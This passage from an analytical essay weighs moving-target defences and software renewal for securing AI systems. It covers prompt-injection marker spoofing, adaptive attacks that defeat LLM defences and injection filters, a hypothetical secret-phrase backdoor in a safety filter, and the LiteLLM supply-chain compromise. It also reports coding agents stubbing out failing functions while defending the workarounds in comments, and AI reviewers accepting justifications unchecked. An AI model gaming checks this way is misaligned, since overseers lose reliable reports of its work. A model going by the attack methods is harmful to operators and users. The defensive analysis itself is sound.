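$$K\,Q\,T_q > T_n.$$

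If the operator has one pool in reserve and needs an hour to make the next, then at 20 milliseconds per query each pool has to last for more than 180,000 queries, or the operator will run out of pools. That is 180 times as many queries as in the tests.

Renewal may work better when the operator can also change the system that the classifier monitors. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) describes a pool of continuously updated models that detect false sensor readings. In simulations, the pool detected disguised attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose above 99% when the operator also changed the electrical properties of some transmission lines, because false readings then had to match a grid that the attacker no longer knew. A text filter has no obvious equivalent, since the operator can't change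 the language people use for their requests.

### Attackers who train their own copies

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested Morphence and three other moving-target designs as malware detectors. They didn't tell their simulated attackers that the detector used several models. In one attack, the attacker sent samples to the detector, recorded its answers, and trained four kinds of model to imitate it. The attacker then looked for altered malware that fooled at least three of the four imitations, and tried it on the real detector.

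At its most successful, this attack evaded detection 96% of the time on each of two collections of Android software. On one of them, the attacker could evade most of the moving-target designs more than 80% of the time after collecting answers to about 100 queries, far fewer than the 1,000 that a Morphence pool lasted in its original tests. The attacker could also evade detection after the query budget ran out and Morphence replaced its models.

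The attack did much worse on Windows software, where the data allowed the attacker to add features to a program but not remove them. Its success rate peaked at 42%, and Morphence was among the hardest defences to evade. But a different attack, which kept altering a sample and checking the detector's answer, averaged a 69% success rate across all the defences tested on the Windows data.

Rashid and Such also submitted successful samples 100 times each. Against Morphence and two of the other moving-target designs, every sample that worked once worked all 100 times. The fourth design, StratDef, uses more varied models and picks among them at random. It was often the hardest to evade, and a successful sample worked again only 53% of the time on the Windows data. This suggests that variety among the models matters more than replacing them often. The experiments altered lists of software features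 rather than working programs, so a real attacker would have more work to do.

*Guardians and Offenders* applies the idea of random choice to chat models.

A 2025 survey of harmful output and its remedies reports that a 2023 design that picked at random among several language models reduced the success rate of attacks from 37.5% to zero. But an attacker who can retry may be able to send the same request until it reaches the most vulnerable model. If one model in five would answer, that takes five attempts on average.

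### Changing the prompt

Changing the text around a request takes far fewer resources than training new models. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) use a method of this kind, called polymorphic prompt assembling, to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model processes. Many programs put markers around the untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can insert a fake closing marker, so that the instructions after it appear to come from the program. Polymorphic prompt assembling therefore picks a different pair of markers at random for each request.

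If there are $n$ pairs, and an attack that guesses wrongly still succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker's chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,p.$$

With 100 pairs and a $p$ of 5%, an attacker's chance of success is 5.95% per attempt. With a million pairs, it falls only to about 5%. More randomness therefore helps very little beyond 100 pairs, because most of the remaining successes bypass the markers. At 5.95% per attempt, an attacker with 20 independent attempts has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

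Wang and colleagues tested 1,200 attacks five times each on four models. Attack success rates ranged from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on Llama 3. Assembling the prompt took 0.06 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues used attacks from earlier research and variants of them, and left adaptive attacks to future work. The fixed wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In a separate test with the same list of markers, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five wordings and 95% with the worst.

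The list of markers is public, and an attacker can reuse a marker that leaks in one answer. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generate a new pair of markers for every request. This reduced the success rate of one newer attack on a Llama model from 88% to 38%. On a DeepSeek model, the drop from 45% to 38% was not statistically significant.

The improvement on Llama probably didn't come from making leaked markers expire, since no markers leaked in those runs and the attack used the same text every time. The new markers also look different from the old ones, and the model may have followed them better. When an attack told the model to repeat its markers, the model did so every time under both schemes, but under the new scheme those markers were useless for the next request.

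### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how much less effective a defence can be when attackers adapt to it. They attacked 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated inputs, scored the results, and revised the most promising inputs. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

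The 12 defences did not include Morphence or polymorphic prompts, but one of them, Spotlighting, also marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The successful attacks were much the same as those that worked without the defence, so changing the delimiters for each request might not have stopped them.

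Nasr and colleagues also tested four filter models that detect prompt injection. The attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. It had access to each filter's confidence score, which an operator would normally hide. Hiding the scores should slow down an automated search, but in a competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated the defences in every scenario with only limited feedback.

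Defences that kept part of the check secret were also broken. One of them, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. An attack designed without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with knowledge of how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Picking a new hidden task for each request might have stopped some of the attacks tailored to MELON, but probably not those that succeeded without being tailored to it.

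These results leave open whether renewal can help filters. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and deliberately didn't study how hard each defence was to break. If a filter changes during a search, the attacker may have to repeat part of the work, but nobody has measured how much extra work this would take against a modern text filter. The photograph and malware results suggest that much of the earlier work would still be useful after the change.

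Retraining on new attacks seems more promising than random variation, because it corrects specific mistakes. *DARWIN* (2026) notes that widely used filter models stay the same after deployment. It pairs a filter with a program that keeps inventing attacks, and continuously trains the filter on them. The filter caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine sets of tests. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training on attacks generated during the training has produced meaningful robustness. But *DARWIN*'s tests don't show how well the filter would work against someone who adapts to its latest version, and a filter that misses 5% of unsafe requests still gives a persistent attacker many chances.

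An operator can also retrain the filter after discovering a successful attack. Like a software patch, this stops people from reusing the attack if the retrained filter recognises it. A weekly schedule would leave a newly discovered attack usable for up to a week, so retraining when new attacks appear makes more sense than waiting for a fixed date.

### Filters the operator cannot update

All of these methods assume that the operator can replace the filter. But some filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, have open weights that anyone can download and run. Even if the developer releases a better version, anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

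A business that runs an open filter to protect its own chatbot has a good reason to install updates, but attackers can download each new version at the same time. They can then see the filter's scores and test as many requests as they like without the business noticing. The business could train its copy further on private data, so that attacks prepared on the public version work less often. Rashid and Such's results suggest that this would give only partial protection, since the attackers in their study evaded detectors they had never had a copy of.

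Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight chat model can delete the filter, and they don't have to hide that from anyone. Signed results don't help, because the same person controls the filter and the program that checks its signature. Test requests would have to come from the developer, who may not know the copy exists. The developer could train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but that person can undo this with further training.

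As with the phone apps discussed earlier, the developer regains some control only if the model needs an online service, which could block copies with an outdated filter. Otherwise, an attack that gets past the original filter will keep working on every copy whose holder doesn't update the filter.

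## How each new version is built, signed and verified

Several people and programs handle a new copy of a filter or inference engine before it reaches the operator's servers. An attacker who controls one of them can make the renewal install malicious code. This attacker doesn't have to break back in, because each renewal reinstalls the malicious code.

### From a source change to a running server

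Suppose an engineer fixes a bug in an inference engine. The fix passes through seven stages before it affects a user's request.

| Stage | What normally happens | What an attacker in control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source change | An engineer edits the code | Hide a malicious line in a useful fix |
| Review | A colleague reads and approves the change | Approve it from a stolen account |
| Build | A server fetches the code and the packages it needs, and compiles them | Add code that isn't in the source |
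| Signing | A private key signs the finished file's fingerprint | Sign a malicious file |
| Publication | A registry stores the file for download | Attach a familiar version label to a different file |
| Rollout | A controller tells the servers which version to install | Choose an old version with a known flaw |
| Start-up | Each server checks the signature and runs the file | Switch off the check |

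A check at one stage rarely reveals tampering at an earlier one. A signature, for example, shows that someone with access to the key signed the file, but not what went into it.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to a safety filter's source code that gives a score of zero to any request containing a secret phrase, and the reviewer overlooks it. The build server compiles the code, the result is signed, and daily restoration installs it on every server. Comparing the filter's settings with signed values doesn't detect the added line, because the threshold hasn't changed. If an engineer notices something odd on one server and wipes it, restoring the supposedly clean image puts the line back.

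### The LiteLLM attack of October 2026

The LiteLLM gateway package was attacked in March 2026, as described in the first section, and again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team soon removed the file but didn't cancel the key.

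On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool. There they found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its source code. The attacker then worked through the release process:

1. They added code to internal repositories that made the build system hand over its secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
2. They proposed a change that would make the release program fetch the package from a malicious repository. They couldn't get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change anyway.
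3. They started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers were enough.

LiteLLM says that its pipeline then "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, which contained malware that stole credentials. The release went out at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM had blocked it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

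A renewal job that fetched the newest container image once a day, at a random time, had an 11% chance of getting the malicious one. A weekly job had a 1.6% chance, and an hourly job was certain to get it. The official image had been safe in March but was malicious this time, so operators were safe only if they had pinned the version of the whole image or used LiteLLM's separate enterprise release.

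Waiting a day before installing anything new would have avoided both attacks. The drawback is that newly patched flaws stay open for another day.

The attack is also a reason to renew secrets. The leaked key still worked 136 days after LiteLLM published it. If LiteLLM had replaced its keys automatically every month, this one would have expired long before October.

### How the risk grows with the number of releases

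Suppose each release independently carries a malicious change with probability $q$. The chance that all $n$ releases are clean is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one malicious release is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

| Releases over a year | $q$ = 1 in 10,000 | $q$ = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Daily | 3.6% | 31% |
| Hourly | 58% | 99.98% |

These values of $q$ are only illustrations. Projects that make the news because of an attack are a poor guide to the rest.

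The chance of at least one malicious release matters most for theft, because a single release can be enough to copy the weights. It matters less for tampering that works only while the malicious version is running. With $n$ releases a year, each version runs for $1/n$ of the year, so the expected share of the year spent running malicious versions is

$$n \times q \times \frac{1}{n} = q.$$

At 1 in 1,000, that is about nine hours a year, whether the operator releases monthly or daily.

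Real releases are not independent, though. A malicious line in the source code stays in every later release until someone notices and removes it. An attacker who takes over the pipeline may also corrupt several releases in a row. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 releases is malicious on average, and that malicious releases come in runs of ten. The chance of at least one run in a year of daily releases is then 3.6%, compared with a 31% chance of at least one malicious release if releases were independent, but each run lasts ten days.

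The probability $q$ can also rise with $n$, because a team that releases more often has less time to check each version. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule for this reason. Releasing less often might not have helped, since the attacker started their own release instead of waiting for the next one, but an unexpected release would be easier to notice in a project that released four times a year.

The same formula applies to accidental defects. In August 2026, a one-line change to LiteLLM made a record of failed requests roughly double in size with every retry. When the team declared version 1.100.0 stable, it had fixed this in a later version but not in 1.100.0. One customer's servers then ran out of memory dozens of times, and a single process reached 61 GB. A defect in July had doubled or tripled some customers' daily spending.

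### Restoring, rebuilding and releasing

At each scheduled renewal, an operator can reinstall the same signed image, rebuild the same source code, or release new source code. Reinstalling adds no new code. Rebuilding adds no new source code, but the build can still go wrong.

A build usually fetches other people's software. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), attackers changed 75 of the 76 version labels of a component that runs the Trivy security scanner in automated builds. A project that requested one of those versions would get the attackers' code, even if its source and the version number in its build script hadn't changed. To prevent this, a build script can identify each component by its fingerprint instead of its label.

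OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, attributes LiteLLM's malicious March releases to a token that leaked through the scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* lists a shared build environment as a contributing factor. A scanner needs access to the code but not to the publishing credentials, so scanning and publishing should run separately.

To separate these risks, let $p$ be the chance that a source change is malicious and $b$ the chance that a build is. With $m$ source changes and $n$ builds, the chance of at least one malicious change or build is

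$$1 - (1-p)^m(1-b)^n.$$

Suppose both chances are 1 in 10,000, and a team makes ten changes a week. With one build a week, the risk over a year is 5.6%. Rebuilding every day raises it to 8.5%. Reinstalling each week's image every day leaves it at 5.6%, because it adds no builds.

### Checking a build against its source

A **reproducible build** gives exactly the same file every time anyone builds the same source. This lets other people check the build server's work:

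1. The developers record the source version, the compiler and the fingerprint of every package the build uses.
2. They remove anything that varies from one build to the next, such as the time of day or the order of files.
3. People on separate machines build the program themselves.
4. They compare their files' fingerprints with that of the official release.

If an attacker adds code on the official build server, the fingerprint of that build no longer matches those from the other builders. In October, rebuilding LiteLLM from its official source would presumably have revealed the attack, because the malicious package came from a different repository. But the comparison has to happen before servers install the release. It also misses malicious code in the official source and a compromised compiler that all the builders use.

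Outsiders can't check model weights by repeating the training, because it would cost too much and small rounding differences would usually produce different numbers. Developers can still sign the finished file. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announces an industry framework for doing so. Like any fingerprint check, checking the signature reveals only changes made after signing.

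Some model files can run code as a server loads them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, describe a flaw in the supposedly safe Keras format that some scanners still missed weeks after it became public. Scanners usually look for known attack patterns. Digregorio and colleagues built a tool that instead loads the model and checks for actions a model shouldn't take, such as starting another program. The tool detected all 31 attacks they had built from known flaws and one unpublished flaw or technique, and raised almost no false alarms on about 78,000 public models. It looks for attacks on the computer, so it wouldn't detect weights trained to make the model misbehave.

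### Recording releases in public

An attacker might send a malicious version to one data centre and the genuine one to everyone else. A public log makes this harder to hide. The developers add every release's fingerprint to the log, which anyone can read, and servers refuse any version that isn't in it.

The log's operator must not be able to remove entries or show different lists to different people. Most such logs therefore combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one remains:

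$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}}).$$

Here $H$ computes a fingerprint and $\|$ joins two values. Changing any entry changes the final fingerprint, and outside witnesses can compare the final fingerprints they have received. A server doesn't have to download the whole log to check that a particular release is included. In a log of a million releases, about 20 fingerprints are enough to prove it.

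A log can't show whether a release is malicious, so someone has to watch for unexpected entries. A log would have done little to stop LiteLLM's October release, which was public from the start.

LiteLLM now signs its releases without a stored key. In the usual version of this method, the build system proves its identity to a certificate service, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. Attackers have no long-lived signing key to steal, but someone who controls the build system could still use it to sign malware.

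### Requiring two people

Two-person approval requires one person to propose a release and another to approve it. This works only if an attacker can't easily act as both. In October, one attacker held both engineers' tokens. The attacker also held the owner's token and, as Jensen and Wang note, could have used it to remove the approval rule.

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) suggests enforcing approval with cryptography. For example, the signing key can be split into two shares, with each approver keeping one on a separate device. Both approvers have to take part in producing a valid signature, so an account owner who disables the approval rule on GitHub still can't sign a release alone.

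### Preventing a return to old versions

An old release keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a flaw in it, so an attacker who controls the rollout could install it and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection works as follows:

1. The developers include a security number in each signed release, and raise it whenever they fix a serious flaw.
2. The server stores the highest number it has accepted in a hardware counter that can't go down.
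3. It refuses any release with a lower number.

If attestation guards the weights, the key service also has to refuse the old version, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn.

Rollback protection can prevent recovery when the newest release is bad. Operators who had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 needed to go back to an earlier version. If the malicious release had also raised the security number, their servers would have rejected every safe version. The developers would then have had to sign the old code again with a higher number.

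### Checking what a server has loaded

Attestation extends these checks to the running server:

1. Fixed code in the hardware computes the fingerprint of the first program before running it. That program does the same for the next, and so on.
2. The hardware combines each fingerprint with the current value of a register $R$:

$$R \leftarrow H(R \,\|\, H(\text{program})).$$

3. A verifier sends the server a random number. The hardware signs it together with $R$, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
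4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for $R$ in its list of approved releases.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key that decrypts the model.

A program can't remove itself from the record, because it can only add to $R$. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) says attestation lets people confirm that a program doesn't copy or leak their data. They can confirm this only if someone has checked the code that matches the program's fingerprint.

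Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, combines several of these methods. When Apple introduced the service in 2024, it said it would add every production release to a public log that nobody could alter unnoticed. The user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running a release in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software for inspection within 90 days.

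The servers have no remote login for administrators. They erase their stored data at every restart by discarding the encryption key, and they periodically replace the memory spaces that handle users' requests. So Apple renews the state of its servers often without releasing new code each time. But outsiders may have to wait up to 90 days to inspect a release, and a malicious release could do a lot of damage before then.

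Few AI services offer this much evidence. *Safety cases we can check together*, a forum post, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the AI system a company releases is the one it tested. It also says proprietary operating systems normally have reproducible builds, which is doubtful because outsiders can't rebuild a program without its source code.

Hardware isolation has limits beyond the forged attestations and later settings changes described earlier. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators also depend on an isolated part of the main processor to protect their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerators.

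An attacker may also be able to leak the weights by combining approved operations in an unintended order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the accelerator's firmware check the order, or merging the operations into larger ones that engineers have verified as a whole. Engineers would have to verify the merged operations again after every change, so frequent releases would take more work.

### When every server runs a different variant

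Diversification conflicts with all of these checks, because each variant has its own fingerprint. If an operator gives each of 1,000 servers its own new variant every day, the verifiers have to recognise 365,000 fingerprints a year. They also have to check that each variant was built from reviewed source code, or an attacker could add a malicious variant's fingerprint to the list of accepted ones.

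The operator could make each variant reproducible by generating it as $V = D(S, k)$, where $D$ is the program that generates variants, $S$ is the reviewed source and $k$ is a random seed. Anyone who knows the seed can generate $V$ again and compare fingerprints. But attackers could do the same, and would then have an exact copy to study. The operator could therefore log the fingerprint of $V$ immediately and publish $k$ only after retiring the variant. With daily renewal, outsiders would discover a fake variant about a day late, and it could already have leaked the weights by then.

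Another option is to generate the variants on an isolated machine that attests to running $D$ on $S$. Verifiers can then accept its signature on each variant immediately. But an attacker who compromises this one machine can approve any number of malicious variants.

Randomising the program after attestation is simpler. Every server loads the same file, with the same fingerprint, and then moves its code around in memory, as Shuffler does. The verifiers need to recognise only one release, and the seed never has to leave the server, but the reviewers also have to check the code that moves the program. As before, the randomisation stops only attacks that depend on memory addresses.

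### Code that rarely changes

The opposite approach is to use a small amount of code, check it thoroughly and change it as little as possible. The SL5 draft partly follows this approach. The enclaves that hold the weights may run only software on an approved list. Engineers must test and sign each program before it enters an enclave, and may not write or edit code interactively inside. The accelerators must also check the signature on everything they run, including the small programs that perform individual mathematical operations.

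Outside the enclaves, AI models may write and run experimental code without a full human review, as long as the code stays on confined machines with few privileges. This lets research code change quickly without giving it direct access to the weights.

The draft doesn't limit the number of releases, and it lets organisations decide how often to review the approved list. But each release needs testing suited to an attack by a powerful state, so daily releases would be very expensive.

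The draft also calls for some diversity. Organisations should have more than one supplier for critical components where feasible, and connections between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. An attacker has to defeat every device to read the traffic, so this is the kind of diversity that Okhravi and colleagues found useful. But the draft quotes a warning from the US standards agency NIST that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations.

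RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run trained models and have no features beyond those they need. They would use fixed software, strict separation between parts of the system, and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important components with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about the design.

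In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe the design of a related project, a data centre with no networking and few staff on site, where delays and interruptions in service are acceptable. They write that adding security controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

RAND says that such facilities could be built today with proven technology, but still recommends detailed design work and prototypes. It suggests them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because intermittent service and the lack of a network make them unsuitable for general uses such as running a popular chatbot.

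Experts also seem interested in verification. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to identify and rank areas of AI security. Hardware isolation came fourth in importance and formal verification ninth. Code renewal wasn't in the top ten, though the ranking shows where the experts wanted more work, not which defence works best.

### When to change the code

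Changing code makes more sense when the software is large, exposed to attackers and likely to contain flaws. Suppose an inference engine has four serious flaws a year, and each patch waits for the next scheduled release. The table compares it with a much smaller program that has one serious flaw every ten years. It gives the average total time per year that flaws stay open on the servers after a patch exists, counting each flaw separately.

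| | Weekly releases | Quarterly releases |
|---|---|---|
| Large inference engine | 14 days | 182 days |
| Small verified program | 8 hours | 4.6 days |
| Chance of a malicious release in a year, at $q$ = 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.4% |

Quarterly releases of the large engine would leave attackers far too much time. Weekly releases would help the small program much less, and may not justify the extra risk of a malicious release. Isolation strengthens the case for leaving the small program unchanged, because an attacker who finds a flaw also needs a way to reach the program.

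Stable code is also easier to monitor. Inference verification recomputes answers to look for hidden data, so it needs software that gives matching results. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal for AI data centres that rival countries could check, pointed out that a new software version can break exact recomputation. The operator then has to freeze the software or keep testing that the results still match.

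An operator can reinstall the same verified image every day but release a new one only four times a year. This removes intruders daily while giving attackers only four scheduled chances a year to slip something into a release. The operator can also randomise memory addresses at every restart and replace keys on a separate schedule, neither of which needs a new build.

Different parts of the service can also change at different rates. The key service, the limit on outgoing data and the program that checks releases rarely change and are small enough to verify thoroughly. This allows the inference engine to receive patches as soon as they pass testing. A flaw in the engine could still expose the weights in memory, but the fixed limit on outgoing data would slow their theft.

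Even code that rarely changes sometimes needs an urgent fix. It would be safer to keep the same approvers and the same physical device for these fixes, and to save time by making each fix as small as possible so that there is less to review. Urgency makes it tempting to relax the approval rules instead, as LiteLLM did in October to release fixes more often.

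## What AI tools do to the costs of attack and renewal

Writing a thoroughly different version of a large program used to take a team of engineers a year or more. AI agents can now do it in weeks. But agents can also reverse-engineer compiled programs and help turn old bugs into working exploits. By the accounting in the first section, cheaper renewal helps the operator only if the attacker's re-entry cost doesn't fall just as fast.

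### Rewriting a program with agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such rewrite in detail. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, Sumner moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, whose models wrote most of the new code.

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. At one point, the writers began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile, and defending these workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

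Sumner merged the new version once it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. On Linux, it passed 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. The models' work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand.

GitHub replaced its code more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the software that runs GitHub's coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), this took three and a half months, about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the migration. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) adds that the existing end-to-end tests ran against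 the new code throughout. Colleagues reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

Using the models cost at most 15 cents per line of new code at GitHub and about 21 cents for Bun, which had about 780,000 lines of Rust by July. At those prices, rewriting an inference engine of 500,000 lines would cost $75,000 to $106,000. Weekly rewrites would cost roughly $4 million to $5.5 million a year, and daily ones $27 million to $39 million. By contrast, a diversifying compiler needs only a new build for each variant. Frequent rewrites make more sense for a small, exposed component, such as the image decoder in the vLLM attack. If the decoder had 10,000 lines, each new version would cost about $2,000.

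Testing also takes time. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new Bun about five weeks after the merge. An operator who released weekly rewrites on that timetable would have six or seven in preparation at once.

### Who checks the new code

People can't read code as fast as agents write it. On 21 October 2026, nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 changes into one product, according to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026). If they had split the changes evenly over a ten-hour day, each engineer would have had about four and a half minutes per change. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones.

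AI reviewers sometimes accept explanations for code without checking them. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project in which agents reconstructed a video game's source code. When the agents departed from the original, they explained why in comments, and the reviewing agent accepted the explanations instead of checking them. A malicious contributor could write such comments deliberately. Sumner's reviewers had instructions to distrust long justifications, which should help, but an attacker could keep the comment short.

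AI rewrites also don't fit the scheme in which outsiders regenerate a variant from a published seed, because nobody could easily repeat 11 days of work by 64 agents and get exactly the same code. Each rewrite is therefore new source code and carries the same release risk as any other source change.

### Same tests, different behaviour

Two versions of a program can pass the same tests and still behave differently. The rewritten Bun passed every test before the merge, but it introduced 19 known regressions (faults the old version didn't have), which the team has since fixed. At that rate, weekly rewrites would introduce about 1,000 regressions a year, though a team would presumably learn to avoid some of them.

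Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the program did some necessary work inside an assertion, a line that checks an assumption. The Zig version always did that work, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the feature worked in developers' test builds and broke for some users. The vLLM flaw CVE-2026-41523 came from a similar mistake, since the engine relied on an assertion for a security check. A rewritten safety filter could lose a check this way, and tests run only on the developers' build wouldn't reveal it.

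Wang and Sengupta (*From Translation to Superset*, 2026) used a looser standard. They had a language model translate Codex CLI, an AI coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used the translation's benchmark scores to refine it. Benchmark scores suit a coding agent because there are many acceptable ways to complete a task. They would be a poor check of how an inference engine handles malformed requests, which attackers look for and benchmarks mostly leave out.

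### Flaws that survive a rewrite

A useful variant behaves the same as the original on honest requests and differently under attack. The Bun rewrite partly achieved this. It copied an off-by-one error that could make the program write one place past the end of a list, and a placeholder value that an agent had left in the new code made the error easier to trigger. On Linux and macOS, the old version had no check to prevent such a write, which attackers can sometimes exploit. The new version crashed instead, which is less dangerous.

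Rust rejects or blocks many memory errors that Zig allows. A single rewrite into a safer language may therefore improve security more than a long series of random variants in the old one. The attack on vLLM relied on a bug in its image decoder, and a decoder written in a memory-safe language might have stopped it permanently. The protection is still incomplete, because about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety, and Bun still uses libraries written in C and C++.

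Programs written by different people can also fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program, then ran each version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than chance would explain.

Copies of one model may have even more in common than students do, because they have the same training. Microsoft gave several models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58% of the time overall and passed 231 tasks on every attempt, so all its failures were on the other 276. If it failed one attempt at a task, another attempt at that task would therefore also fail at least 75% of the time, compared with 42% if the failures had been spread evenly over all the tasks. This is only indirect evidence about shared security flaws, since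 two failed attempts can contain different mistakes.

Some models' results vary more between attempts than others'. Kimi-K3 passed 476 of the tasks at least once but only 68 every time, while Claude Opus 5 passed 401 at least once and 241 every time. An operator who generated variants with Kimi-K3 would probably get more variety but would have to discard more versions that didn't work.

Even a modest overlap helps attackers. Let $s$ be the chance that a flaw known to the attacker remains exploitable after a rewrite. An attacker who knows $k$ flaws then has a

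$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

chance that at least one still works, if the flaws survive independently. With five flaws and a 10% chance of survival for each, the attacker has a 41% chance of getting back in without finding anything new. If each has a 50% chance of survival, that rises to 97%.

### Taking a new version apart

Many moving-target designs assume that each new version forces the attacker to do slow, skilled work. Decompilation, the reconstruction of source code from a compiled program, used to require such work. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) quotes a description of it as historically "brutally difficult, time consuming" and reports that a community devoted to it closed in October 2026 because AI had made it too easy.

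*Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four.

Agents do especially well when they can check their own work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that many game decompilation projects aim for source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. An agent can therefore keep trying until each function matches, without a person to judge the results. According to the same article, volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games that made the news, and AI mostly finished the last part.

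Heumann's project shows how much the check matters. In the first month, four agents reconstructed about 80% of a 2009 shooting game. The game started and the code was readable, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out some. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test comparing each function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the functions now match byte for byte.

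The project took three months and more than 500 billion tokens, over six times as many as the Bun rewrite. The two projects used different models and methods, but the comparison suggests that reconstructing a whole program can take more computation than writing a new version. But an attacker rarely needs to reconstruct the whole program. Removing a licence check may require understanding only a few functions, and an agent can compare the new version with an old one that the attacker has already analysed.

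Attackers can often check their work automatically, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders can make checking harder when the test involves their server. For example, a video service that detected an altered app could wait a few days before cutting off the account, so the attacker's agent couldn't easily tell which change was detected.

When analysis gets cheaper, defenders have to renew their code more often. Suppose a pirate earns $1,000 a day from an altered video app and pays a specialist $3,000 to analyse each new version. FlipIt implies that the pirate gives up if new versions arrive more often than every three days. If an agent can do the analysis for $50, the app's developer has to replace the code more often than every 72 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but for any given daily earnings, the interval shrinks in proportion to the cost of analysis.

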